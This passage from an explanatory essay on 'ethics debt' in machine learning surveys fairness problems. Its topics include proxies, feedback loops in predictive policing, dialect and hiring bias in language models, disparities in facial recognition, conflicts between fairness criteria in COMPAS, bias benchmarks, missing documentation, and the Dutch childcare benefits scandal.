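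A proxy often carries useful information too. Huang and colleagues give the example of the German Credit dataset, which researchers often use to test lending models. Its housing feature correlates with both sex and credit risk, so dropping it to keep out information about sex also loses some information about risk. They also cite a study of mortgage lending in Chicago and Los Angeles, which found that lenders more often steered minority borrowers towards loans backed by the Federal Housing Administration, which are considered more expensive. A model that uses the type of loan would therefore pick up some information about race from the lenders' past behaviour. Huang and colleagues consider it very difficult, and sometimes almost impossible, to separate a proxy's legitimate influence from its connection to a protected attribute. A team can still check which features have such a connection,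 and it starts to build up ethics debt when it skips that check.

### What the objective rewards

A training objective usually averages over all records, so a group's influence depends on its size. In a dataset of 900 majority and 100 minority applicants, an adjustment that corrects nine errors in the majority and causes eight in the minority reduces the total by one. Training to minimise total errors therefore favours the adjustment, even though it lowers the majority's error rate by only one percentage point and raises the minority's by eight.

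This conflict arises only when the same rule can't suit both groups. Years in the current job might predict repayment well for most applicants but poorly for a minority that often does seasonal work. A model with enough features and enough minority records could learn both patterns, but with few minority records it tends to apply the majority's pattern to everyone. The loan model that Tukur and colleagues described failed in much the same way.

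The measure an industry uses to compare products can reinforce a poor objective. Obermeyer and colleagues note that the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used health algorithms by how well they predicted costs. On that test, a developer who switched the label from cost to health would appear to have made the product worse.

A team can add a fairness criterion to the objective, but it must first choose among several. Huang and colleagues recommend setting a tolerable gap between groups, because requiring exactly equal approval rates can make a model much less useful. They admit that choosing the size of the gap is hard. A team that never discusses the gap is still making a choice, because an objective with no fairness term allows a gap of any size.

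### When decisions become training data

Companies often retrain their models on new records, many of which result from the previous model's decisions. If those decisions determine what the company gets to observe, they can create a feedback loop in which an early mistake keeps producing data that seems to confirm it.

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) worked out mathematically how a feedback loop arises when police use crime records to decide where to patrol. In their simplest model, one officer visits one of two areas each day, chosen at random with probability proportional to the crimes already on record there. If the officer finds a crime, the area's record grows by one. The researchers represent the records as an urn of red and black balls, one colour for each area. The officer draws a ball, visits the matching area and puts the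 ball back, adding another of the same colour if a crime is found.

When both areas have the same crime rate, a good system would eventually split the patrols evenly. This one does not, because its long-run split is a random draw from a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of balls. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely, from no patrols in the red area to all of them. If it starts with 30 red balls and 10 black ones because police used to patrol the red area more heavily, the red area will on average get three quarters of the patrols in the long run.

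A small real difference in crime between two areas grows into an extreme difference in patrols. If patrols find crime on 10 percent of visits to one area and 11 percent of visits to the other, the system eventually sends every patrol to the second area, with probability 1. Each visit there adds slightly more recorded crime on average, which leads to more visits, while the neglected area produces fewer and fewer records that could correct the error.

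Reports from residents weaken the loop, since people can call the police from an area that no officer is visiting. Suppose the crime rates are 10 and 20 percent, so the second area has two thirds of the crime. If the system weights residents' reports and officers' discoveries equally, 73 percent of patrols go to the second area under Ensign and colleagues' formula. If officers' discoveries get nine tenths of the weight, the share rises to 91 percent. The researchers also showed that police can avoid the runaway effect by changing which incidents they feed into the system, without altering the system.

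Their model assumes, in the police's favour, that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go. It also leaves out a lot, including every fact about a crime except that it happened, but more realistic simulations have had similar results. Lum and Isaac (2016), whose work Ensign and colleagues built on, simulated a commercial system called PredPol with drug-crime records from Oakland and found that it kept sending police back to the same neighbourhoods. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) simulated patrols in Baltimore, which were less evenly spread across neighbourhoods after about a year than on the first day. None of these studies followed a real police force over time, so they are better evidence of how the loop works than of how large its effects are in any actual city.

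Lending has the same structure. The bank that refuses everyone in South will never find out that they would have repaid. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) sorts feedback loops into five types, based on whether decisions affect who gets sampled, the individuals, their features, their outcomes or the model. One refused loan could set off several of these, because it keeps the applicant out of the next dataset and may leave them with a lower income the next time they apply. According to the same work, fairness corrections that succeed at first often do less well after several rounds of decisions. If a bank corrects its model once and then retrains it on its own decisions, the bias may return.

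### What text contributes to a language model

Language models go through similar steps with far more data. In pretraining, a developer trains the model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a collection of text. The label is whatever somebody wrote next. In post-training, or alignment, the developer adapts the model to follow instructions and human preferences. This stage uses curated examples and often a reward model, a second model trained on people's ratings to predict which of two answers they would prefer. The main model then learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

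Text on the internet contains much more of some kinds of English than others. Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found that language models could show covert prejudice against speakers of African American English even when they expressed none openly. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports that models still judge the writers of tweets in that dialect less favourably, and that naming the dialect often makes the bias stronger. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) found that models associated dialect speakers with negative traits and made decisions that reflected those associations. Of two models compared in that paper, the larger was usually more biased, so increasing a model's size doesn't seem to be enough to remove the bias.

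*The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) examines where the disadvantage for African American English arises. The study tested models on 1,200 reasoning problems, each written in both standard American English and African American English. All eight models in the main comparison did worse overall on the African American English versions. With step-by-step reasoning, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fell from 91.1 percent in standard English to 88.0 percent in African American English. This was a smaller drop than that of Llama 8B, a much older and smaller model, which fell from 55.9 to 50.2 percent.

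One possible cause of the gap was the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. It breaks African American English into slightly more tokens, about 0.07 extra per word. To test this, Elle made nine open models process the problems one character at a time, which should have closed the gap if the splitting caused it. The gap widened in five models and narrowed in four, so at least part of the cause must be in what the models learned during training.

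Elle also measured how well nine pretrained models predicted each version of the text. On average, they gave the correct next token a probability about 43 percent lower in African American English than in standard English. Elle then compared how training on each text would adjust a model's parameters. On a scale where 1 means the adjustments point in the same direction, two unrelated texts in standard English scored 0.57, but the two versions of a single problem scored 0.35. This suggests that training on standard English may teach a model less about the dialect than one would expect from texts with the same meaning. Elle trained no models, however, so the experiments can't show when in training the gap appears or whether more dialect text would close it.

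### What human ratings contribute

Developers can use post-training to correct what pretraining got wrong, but the ratings and examples they use have biases of their own. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models and automated judges preferred the more structured of two answers 89.5 percent of the time, and traced such preferences partly to skewed training data. Reward models can also inherit biases from pretraining, because they usually start out as pretrained language models. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on the same preferences but different base models. Those based on Google's Gemma gave higher scores to words about relationships, while those based on Meta's Llama gave higher scores to words about achievement. Neither preference is unfair to anyone, but the result suggests that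 ratings from a balanced group of people may not produce a balanced reward model.

Reward models do not consistently correct dialect bias. Elle tested ten of them by pairing the same correct answer with versions of the question in different dialects. Eight gave significantly different scores depending on the dialect. On average they favoured standard English in programming problems and African American English in logic and planning, so their influence on a model would depend on the subject.

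The largest recent experiment on hiring suggests that post-training can also create large differences between groups. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) tested 29 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, on 177 occupations that cover nearly half of American employment. The researchers generated artificial résumés from public labour data and stated each candidate's sex, race and disability status in a standard block of text. Each model made 70,800 choices between two candidates. Because the researchers knew every candidate's qualifications exactly, they could calculate how much weight a model put on group membership.

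The aligned models selected women 13 percent more often than otherwise identical men, an advantage worth about as much as an extra year of education. They selected Black candidates 8 percent more often than otherwise identical White ones, and disabled candidates 6 percent less often than others. These results differ from those of older experiments, in which human employers gave 32 percent fewer positive responses to Black applicants and 41 percent fewer to disabled ones, and slightly favoured women. A company that replaced its recruiters with one of these models might reduce some kinds of discrimination and increase others.

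To find the source of the differences, Wang and colleagues compared ten aligned models with their pretrained versions. Alignment increased the advantage for women by 396 percent, the advantage for Black candidates by 413 percent, and the disability penalty by 152 percent. But the pretrained models hardly responded to qualifications either, and alignment raised the weight of every qualification by 235 to 352 percent, so part of the amplification reflects models choosing less randomly. The disability penalty shrank relative to the weight on qualifications, although disabled candidates still lost more selections than before.

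Wang and colleagues looked for an explanation in the alignment data of Olmo 3, the only family of models in their sample with fully open training data. Among 110,295 safety-related examples, 4.6 percent mentioned disability, not far below the figures for race (5.1 percent) and gender (5.8 percent). But examples that argued for a group's equal standing were 40 percent rarer for disability than for race, and 34 percent rarer than for gender. Probably nobody left disabled people out deliberately, and the developers just hadn't compared the groups. The researchers didn't retrain Olmo with more examples about disability, so it is only a plausible guess that the shortage caused the penalty.

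## Why a system can pass its tests and still be unfair

A system's requirements and tests cover only what somebody thought to include. An ordinary software test checks whether an output is correct, but a fairness test compares how a system treats different groups, so testers first have to decide which groups and outcomes to compare. Johnson, Magalhaes and de Souza Santos (2025), in *Bita*, describe a chat assistant that helps testers with these decisions. When they tried it on a test plan for a sign language translator, its feedback was that the plan left out older signers and variation in signing speed. A translator could pass every test in that plan and still work badly for older signers.

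### How an average hides a group

The bank's lending model met its accuracy requirement despite a much higher error rate for the minority. The smaller a group is, the less its errors affect the average. A system that is 97 percent accurate for 90 percent of its users and 70 percent accurate for the other 10 percent scores 0.9 × 97 + 0.1 × 70 = 94.3 percent overall, which passes a requirement of 94 percent. If the smaller group made up only 3 percent of users, the system could get all of their cases wrong and still pass with 94.09 percent.

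The best-known demonstration with real products is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. It sorted the faces by sex and by skin type, using a scale from dermatology for the latter. Error rates reached 34.7 percent for darker-skinned women, compared with 0.8 percent for lighter-skinned men.

Existing benchmarks, the standard sets of test photographs, were poorly suited to finding this. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6 percent of one benchmark, IJB-A, and 86.2 percent of another, Adience. A program that is correct for 99 percent of lighter-skinned people and 75 percent of darker-skinned people would score 95.7 percent on a benchmark with Adience's mix.

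### Face recognition today

Face recognition has improved a great deal since then. Policing Insight reported in 2026 that the leading algorithms in tests by NIST, the US standards agency, have false positive rates below 0.5 percent for non-white faces, still slightly higher than for white faces. But not everyone uses the leading algorithms.

British police search a national database of about 19 million custody photographs roughly 25,000 times a month. An officer submits a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from a security camera, and the algorithm scores how similar each stored face is. It can return only the faces that score above a threshold. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the algorithm in use, version 5.5 of Cognitec's product. Scientists photographed 401 volunteers, mostly actors and police cadets, and searched for them among about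 180,000 images.

With no threshold, the algorithm ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches, or 99.9 percent. The laboratory then set thresholds and measured the hit rate and the false positive rate. The hit rate is how often the algorithm finds a person who is in the database. The false positive rate is how often it returns a match for someone who isn't in the database.

| Person in the photograph | Hit rate at threshold 0.9 | False positives at 0.9 | Hit rate at threshold 0.8 | False positives at 0.8 |
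|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 91.9% | 0% | 99.0% | 2.7% |
| White | 91.3% | 0% | 98.7% | 0.04% |
| Asian | 97.9% | 0% | 99.4% | 4.0% |
| Black | 86.9% | 0% | 99.2% | 5.5% |
| Black women | 90.1% | 0% | 99.4% | 9.9% |
| Black men | 83.0% | 0% | 98.9% | 0.4% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the hit rates are almost equal across groups, but searches with a Black person's photograph produce false matches over a hundred times as often as searches with a White person's. The figure for Black people also averages over a large difference between women and men. At 0.9, the false matches disappear, but the algorithm misses more Black people than White or Asian people. A test that measured only one of these rates could make either setting look fair.

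A false match can make a suspect of anyone whose custody photograph is in the database. Which of these people are at risk also depends on whom the police search for. At a threshold of 0.7, Black women made up 37 percent of the top-ranked false matches when the laboratory weighted all groups equally, but only 9 percent when it weighted them by arrest numbers. The laboratory concluded that the mix of people in the submitted photographs can matter more than bias in the algorithm.

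The British Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports as its main result that, at the setting police use, the algorithm finds the true match in over 99 percent of searches. The Home Office acknowledges in the next paragraph that the algorithm is more likely to wrongly include some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". It has bought a replacement from another company, Idemia, and says the new algorithm has accurate settings with no significant differences between groups.

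Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that Home Office tests in 2022 had already found more false positives for women and differences between racial groups. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that police were also running an old version of the software. The current version was 5.9, and Cognitec said its upgrades had greatly reduced bias. If so, part of this ethics debt remained only because nobody installed a newer version.

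The police rely on trained staff to catch false facial recognition matches. But in November 2026, the police inspectorate for England and Wales found that some investigators didn't know a match was only a lead, not evidence, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which cites a Guardian article. The inspectors also said the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

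### Three fairness criteria

Anyone who compares groups has to decide what should be equal between them. Suppose a tool predicts which defendants will commit another crime. Let Y = 1 if a person reoffends and 0 if not, let Ŷ = 1 if the tool labels the person high risk and 0 if not, and let A be the person's group, either a or b. P(X | Z) means the probability of X among people for whom Z is true.

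Demographic parity requires the tool to label the same share of each group high risk:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

Equalised odds requires equal error rates. People who don't reoffend must have the same chance of a high-risk label in both groups (the false positive rate), and people who do reoffend must have the same chance of a low-risk label (the false negative rate):

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = b)

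P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, A = b)

Equal predictive value requires a high-risk label to mean the same thing in both groups, so that the same share of the people who get it go on to reoffend:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = b)

All three criteria sound reasonable, but they matter to different people. A judge who reads "high risk" on a form will want equal predictive value, while a defendant who isn't going to reoffend has more reason to care about the false positive rate. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) considers demographic parity well suited to hiring or university admissions but hard to justify for predicting crime.

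### Why the criteria conflict

Chouldechova showed that equalised odds and equal predictive value generally can't both hold if one group reoffends more often than the other. The proof takes a few lines. Suppose a group has N people, and a share p of them, called the base rate, reoffend. The tool has a false negative rate FNR, so it correctly labels pN × (1 − FNR) people high risk. Its predictive value, PPV, is the share of high-risk labels that are correct, so for every correct label there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. The number of people it wrongly labels high risk is therefore pN × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing this by the (1 − p)N people who don't reoffend gives the false positive rate:

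FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If PPV and FNR are the same in two groups but p is different, FPR has to be different too. Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 for two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 50 and 20 percent:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correct high-risk labels | 400 | 160 |
| People who don't reoffend | 500 | 800 |
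| Wrong high-risk labels | 100 | 40 |
| Predictive value | 80% | 80% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

A harmless person in group A is four times as likely to get the high-risk label as a harmless person in group B. The tool also fails demographic parity, because it labels half of group A high risk but a fifth of group B.

The developers could instead give both groups a false positive rate of 10 percent and keep the false negative rate at 20 percent. The tool would then wrongly label 50 people in group A and 80 in group B as high-risk. Its predictive value would be 89 percent for group A but only 67 percent for group B, so one in three high-risk labels in group B would be wrong.

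The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or if the tool never labels a harmless person high risk. It also shrinks as the tool gets more accurate. With a predictive value of 95 percent and a false negative rate of 5 percent, the false positive rates would be 5 and 1.25 percent. But no correction to the code or the training data will remove the conflict from an imperfect tool while the base rates differ. Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for tools that give scores instead of labels.

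### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS, a tool made by Northpointe, scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. ProPublica journalists compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with whether they reoffended over the next two years, and concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Among defendants who didn't reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to be rated high risk. Among those who did reoffend, Black defendants were about half as likely as White defendants to be rated low risk.

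Northpointe replied that COMPAS satisfied equal predictive value. Another group of critics, Flores and colleagues, found that it also passed a test for calibration, which requires that people with the same score reoffend at the same rate regardless of group.

Both sides had calculated correctly. Chouldechova re-analysed the records of 6,150 defendants and confirmed that COMPAS roughly met both of its defenders' criteria but failed equalised odds. Of these defendants, 51 percent of Black defendants reoffended, compared with 39 percent of White defendants. The odds of reoffending, p/(1 − p), were therefore 1.04 for Black defendants and 0.64 for White defendants. If the predictive values and false negative rates had been equal, the false positive rate would have been about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for White defendants. Black defendants also had a lower false negative rate, which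 widened the gap further. Some critics blamed ProPublica's choice of threshold, but large differences remained at the higher threshold they preferred.

Chouldechova also calculated how unequal error rates can affect sentencing. Suppose a court gives everyone with a high-risk label the longest permitted sentence and everyone else the shortest. Among people who won't reoffend, the average difference between the groups equals the gap between the two sentences multiplied by the gap between the false positive rates. If the sentences differ by a year, people in group A who won't reoffend will serve 12 × (0.20 − 0.05) = 1.8 months more on average than their counterparts in group B. But some courts use risk scores to decide who gets help to avoid reoffending. In that case a false positive may benefit the person, and the same error rates would favour group A.

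### Does a failed criterion prove injustice?

An imperfect tool has to fail at least one fairness criterion when base rates differ, so a failure doesn't by itself prove that the tool is unjust. A tool can even fail equalised odds while treating people with the same risk exactly alike. Suppose everyone's true risk of reoffending is either 20 or 80 percent, and a tool estimates these risks accurately and labels everyone at 80 percent as high risk. If half the people in one town and a fifth of those in another have the higher risk, the tool's false positive rate will be 20 percent in the first town and about 6 percent in the second. To make the rates equal, it would have to treat two people with the same risk differently because they live in different towns.

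This argument is a good reply to anyone who treats unequal error rates as proof of bias, but it is weaker as a defence of any particular tool because the base rates may be wrong. Courts and police record only the crimes they find out about, so a group that police watch more closely will seem to reoffend more. A tool can have equal predictive value across groups on these records and still overstate that group's risk. Similarly, the hospital algorithm predicted spending accurately for both races but underestimated how ill Black patients were.

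Different base rates don't excuse every gap either. In the face recognition test, the laboratory calculated false positives only from searches for people who weren't in the database, and balanced the database by sex and ethnicity. So Chouldechova's formula didn't require the algorithm to produce more false matches for Black women than for White men.

In other cases it is hard to tell whether a difference in treatment is harmful bias. The language models that favoured women and Black candidates and penalised disabled ones were choosing between otherwise identical résumés. Wang and colleagues also found that the models penalised all three groups more when a résumé listed no work experience. They suggest that the models may use group membership to guess at missing qualifications, as human employers do. It is an open question whether those guesses are accurate, so the pattern "could be rational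 inference or harmful bias", though even an accurate guess judges a person by the average of a group.

Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and no formula can settle which errors are worse. A team can still decide this for its own system and write down why. Putting the decision off is expensive because changing the fairness criterion after release means changing a running system. Huang and colleagues add that lenders must be able to justify their choice of criterion to regulators.

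### Groups that a test can't measure

All three criteria require testers to know which group each person belongs to. Many companies never collect this information, and developers who delete the column for sex to prevent bias also lose the data they need to check for it. Testers can use a proxy instead, but this usually makes a gap look smaller than it is. In the earlier example of two postcodes, the staff's approval rates for the two groups differed by 20 points. An auditor who knew only people's postcodes would find a gap of 16 points. If each group made up 70 percent of its postcode instead of 90, the auditor would find a gap of only 8 points.

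Even with complete records, some groups are too small to test. The face recognition study had 377 volunteers from its three main ethnic groups, including 60 Black women. Dividing the volunteers further into four age bands would have left 24 subgroups averaging fewer than 16 people. If a system gets 5 percent of a subgroup wrong, a tester who tries it once on each of 16 members has a 44 percent chance (0.95 to the power of 16) of seeing no errors.

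Testing fewer people can also make it easier for a system to pass. The National Physical Laboratory considers a system equitable if the differences between groups are not statistically significant, meaning that chance could plausibly explain them. At a threshold of 0.85, searches for Black women gave false matches 1.2 percent of the time and searches for White women gave none, but the laboratory judged such differences too small to be significant in its sample. It had recruited 401 volunteers partly because a smaller number would have made real differences harder to detect.

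### Equally accurate models can treat people differently

Developers often train several versions of a model and release the most accurate. But versions with the same accuracy can make their mistakes on different people. Suppose two models each get 100 out of 1,000 loan applicants wrong. The first makes 70 of its mistakes on the 900 majority applicants and 30 on the 100 minority applicants. The second makes 90 mistakes on the majority and 10 on the minority. Both are 90 percent accurate, but the minority's error rate is 30 percent with the first model and 10 percent with the second. If the team looks only at accuracy, it has no reason to prefer either model and may pick the less fair one by chance.

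The choice between the two models can affect individual people even when the group figures are identical. If the models have no mistakes in common, their decisions differ for 200 of the 1,000 applicants. Whether those 200 people get a loan depends on which model the bank happened to release, and they would not learn this from an explanation of the released model's decision.

Equally accurate alternatives also weaken a common defence of unfair systems, that making them fair would reduce accuracy too much. If the team could have used the second model, the first model's extra mistakes on minority applicants brought no gain in overall accuracy.

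### Test data with the same faults as the training data

Testing a model on records held back from training shows whether it has merely memorised its examples, but those records usually come from the same source as the training records and so have the same faults. A bank's records contain no repayment outcomes for the people it refused, so the test can't show whether the model wrongly refuses people like them. A model that copied any prejudices of Amazon's recruiters would score well on a test based on their decisions.

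Separately collected test data can also be misleading. The photographs in the British face recognition test were mostly sharp and well posed, because the photographers took another picture if one came out blurred. The laboratory warned that similarity scores can change with image quality, so a threshold may need adjusting for real cases. Bot Mutiny reports that inspectors found police officers uploading blurred pictures and pictures with several faces to the system. Differences between groups in such searches could be smaller or larger than in the test.

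A system that passed its tests can also become unfair after release. Huang and colleagues point out that developers often set a threshold by hand, using the data they have at the time. If the mix of applicants changes, the same threshold may no longer keep the gap between groups within the limit the developers chose.

### Bias tests for language models

Language models do too many different things for one accuracy figure to describe them, so researchers test them for bias with sets of questions. In a widely used set called BBQ, the model reads a description of two people and gets a question that the description doesn't answer. For example, an old man and a younger man are talking in a park, and the question is which of them has trouble remembering things. The correct answer is that nobody can tell, and a model that picks the old man is relying on a stereotype.

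Models now do well on this test, but much of their success may depend on recognising the names of groups. In *ImplicitBBQ*, Vedula, Anghan and colleagues (2026) rewrote the questions to hint at a person's group without naming it. For example, "the old man" became "Person A", who was described as having wrinkles. The researchers drew 140 hints from a database of everyday associations and asked 110 people which group each one suggested. They kept the 60 hints on which people largely agreed, covering age, gender, region, religion, caste and wealth. They had to drop race because none of its hints reached enough agreement.

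They then tested 11 models, eight of them open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters. The table shows the results for questions that the text doesn't answer. Accuracy is the share of replies that said the text gave no answer. The bias score runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no leaning towards stereotypes and 1 means every reply is stereotypical.

| Model | Accuracy, group named | Accuracy, group hinted at | Bias, group named | Bias, group hinted at |
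|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight open-weight models (average) | 0.87 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.89 | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.09 |

Vedula and colleagues replaced the hints with irrelevant details, such as a blue pen, to check whether the rewording itself had confused the models. The open-weight models then scored at least 0.93, so the drop must have come from what the hints suggest about people. Bias was strongest for caste, averaging 0.60 among open-weight models, and weakest for gender, which researchers have studied most.

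The three commercial models also guessed more often when the researchers only hinted at a group, but their guesses leaned much less towards stereotypes. The researchers tested these small, inexpensive models on only 600 questions to save money, so the results are weak evidence about the most capable systems. Still, a buyer comparing Claude 4.5 Haiku with the open-weight model Qwen3-32B on the ordinary test would have seen no difference, because both scored 0.98. With hints, Claude scored 0.68 and Qwen scored 0.40.

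Telling the open-weight models to be fair and showing them five example questions with answers reduced average bias from 0.31 to 0.06, though bias about caste remained at 0.23.

Several earlier studies also found that models which seem unbiased when asked directly can show bias in other ways. Li, Shirado and Das (2025), in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, had models invent characters from different groups and then decide what each would do, such as whether to leave home before a possible flood. The decisions differed by group in nearly all the simulations. These differences pointed in the same direction as real ones that social scientists have measured, which makes this a less clear case of bias, but the models greatly exaggerated them.

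Researchers disagree about whether more capable models are less biased. Li and colleagues found that more advanced models showed less bias when asked directly but more in the simulations. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) also reports stronger hidden stereotypes in more capable models, and *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes similar findings by Bai and colleagues. Vedula and colleagues found no consistent relationship between bias and model size.

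Even tests that detect bias reliably may not show which model has the least. In *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) used ten published or custom-made tests to look for gender bias about occupations in ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Eight of the tests found bias. The other two, including BBQ, found almost none, because the models nearly always gave the neutral answer. The researchers ranked the models by each of the eight tests, and the rankings agreed no better than chance, scoring 0.07 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement).

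The tests may have disagreed partly because the models were too similar to rank, or because the tests were too short, with 12 to 40 questions each. Guey and colleagues therefore added six older or weaker models. Several tests became more internally consistent, but they still didn't agree with one another, so they probably measure different things. With so few models, the study can rule out strong agreement between the tests but not weak agreement.

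The models even favoured different groups in different tests. When they had to choose between two equal candidates for a job, they mostly chose the woman, and in a similar test of social class they chose the working-class candidate in 273 of 278 decisions. When they wrote freely or had to work out whom a pronoun referred to, they followed the usual stereotypes. A company that tests a model only on hiring decisions could conclude that it favours women, then use it to write job advertisements that contain stereotypes about men's and women's work.

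A model may also keep an association that none of its answers reveal. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked inside several open-weight models for the pattern that represents how expert a user is. A user's gender, race and social class affected this pattern even when the models' answers did not differ between groups. Altering the pattern directly changed the models' answers, including their hiring decisions. The experiment doesn't show that the association harms anyone in normal use, but it gives developers a reason to repeat bias tests whenever they change the model or use it for a new task.

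## How missing records and unclear responsibility add to the debt

Repeating a bias test after every change helps most if the team kept the earlier results. Missing records are themselves a form of ethics debt, and they make unfairness harder to repair because a team has to find out what it built before it can change it.

Missing records are a familiar problem in AI engineering. Bogner and colleagues report that teams often track model and data versions poorly, "if at all". The antipatterns they list include undocumented data collection and missing metadata (descriptions of what each field in a dataset means). Tukur and colleagues count documentation and communication debt as one of seven main classes of AI technical debt.

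### What a team loses with each missing record

Suppose the bank has used its lending model for five years and the people who built it have left. An applicant complains that the bank refused her unfairly three years ago, and a new team has to find out whether she is right.

To explain why a model refused an applicant, the team first needs the version that scored her. If nobody saved it, the team has to rebuild it from the data, code and settings of the time. Training usually involves some randomness, so even with all of these, the rebuilt model might approve her, and the team still couldn't explain the original refusal.

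If nobody recorded where the training data came from, the team can't tell which applicants are missing from it or whether the bank had overcharged some of the borrowers in it. An engineer may also have saved space by keeping monthly averages and deleting the individual entries.

The label and the threshold raise similar questions. "Repaid" could mean that a borrower paid everything back, or only that no payment was more than 90 days late. The threshold of 0.70 could reflect a careful comparison of bad loans and wrong refusals, or somebody may have picked a round number for a demonstration. A new manager who doesn't know how it was chosen will probably be reluctant to change it. And if the old files record only "tested for bias", nobody knows whether the test covered disability or only compared men with women.

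Records also determine whether the bank can find other people with the same problem. Suppose the team discovers that a fault lowered the scores of self-employed applicants by 0.05 for six months. The bank wrongly refused those with recorded scores from 0.65 up to 0.70. If it stored the scores, a clerk can list these people in an afternoon. If it stored only the word "refused", the team has to score every refused self-employed applicant from those months again, with a model it may not be able to rebuild.

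If no document gives anyone the authority to overrule the model or switch it off, a complaint can pass between the lending department, the software team and the lawyers while the model keeps refusing people loans.

Ordinary technical debt takes more work to fix over time, but a team can usually still fix it. Someone who chooses a threshold can write down the reason in a few minutes that day, but once everyone who knew the reason has left, the team may be unable to recover it.

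### Opaque models and undocumented systems

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) defines a black box as a system whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose internal workings they don't know. A large neural network is opaque in this sense, because its developers can look up every parameter and still struggle to explain why it refused someone. With an undocumented system, by contrast, people once knew the important facts or could easily have found them out, but nobody kept a record of them.

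A table that gives ten points for one answer and five for another is easy to read, but there may be no record of who chose the points or why. A neural network can be better documented, with excellent records of its data, tests and owners.

Opaque models and missing records need different repairs. Researchers can keep studying an opaque model as long as somebody has a copy, and better methods may explain it later, but no method will recover a reason that only a former employee knew. Opacity doesn't excuse poor records either. A team that can't explain how its model produces its outputs can still write down which groups it tested the model on, using existing standard forms such as datasheets and model cards.

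### When nobody answers for the result

Nissenbaum argued in 1996 that accountability erodes when society hands important functions to computers, and *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) takes up that argument. Two of the ethics antipatterns in Bogner and colleagues' study, unmanaged social impact and undefined human accountability, come from Matthews's *Patterns and Antipatterns, Principles, and Pitfalls* (2019).

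Matthews cites Indiana, which automated its decisions on who could get welfare. Errors in the new system made it almost impossible for many people to submit the required paperwork. The state treated any departure from the rigid new process as a refusal to cooperate and cancelled the person's benefits. An agency that measured only its spending could have mistaken those cancellations for savings.

Matthews adds that an organisation may have little reason to investigate errors that harm only the people it decides about. A defendant who reports an error in criminal justice software may be told that guilty people always complain.

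When accountability is undefined, blame can shift to the computer or to an employee. Staff can say "I just do what the computer tells me", which spares them the moral burden of a hard decision. Or the organisation can blame an employee who had little real control. Elish calls such a person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the impact in a crash. Her example is Air France Flight 447, whose pilots were blamed for failing to recover from a stall after the autopilot shut off.

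If a bank's loan officer confirms 200 of a model's recommendations a day without seeing the reasons for them, she can blame the model for a wrong refusal, while the bank can say that she made the final decision.

Matthews doubts that having a person approve every decision is the best use of human oversight. She suggests spending some of the money saved by automation on teams that investigate reported errors and can change the outcome. She also warns that publishing information about a system achieves little unless someone is responsible for acting on it.

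### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch government helps parents pay for childcare, and about 583,000 households were receiving this benefit in 2020. The benefits office, part of the tax authority, pays first and checks later, which leaves it open to fraud. From 2011, partly because of political choices, it focused increasingly on catching fraudsters. Pressure to do so grew after a criminal group brought people from Bulgaria to the Netherlands and collected benefits in their names. The office then treated many innocent parents as fraudsters and demanded thousands of euros back from some of them. Mark Rutte's government eventually resigned over the affair.

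The office had used a risk model since 2013. The main official account of how it worked is *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 investigation by the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. The office trained the model on past applications that staff had found correct or incorrect. The resulting scorecard gave points for each of several dozen indicators, such as the distance between home and the childcare centre, and the points determined a risk score from 0 to 1.

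The model scored every new application and every change to an existing one. Each month, staff checked the 100 with the highest scores by hand. A high score could delay a family's payment, and the office usually asked for supporting documents. These staff couldn't see which indicators had produced the score.

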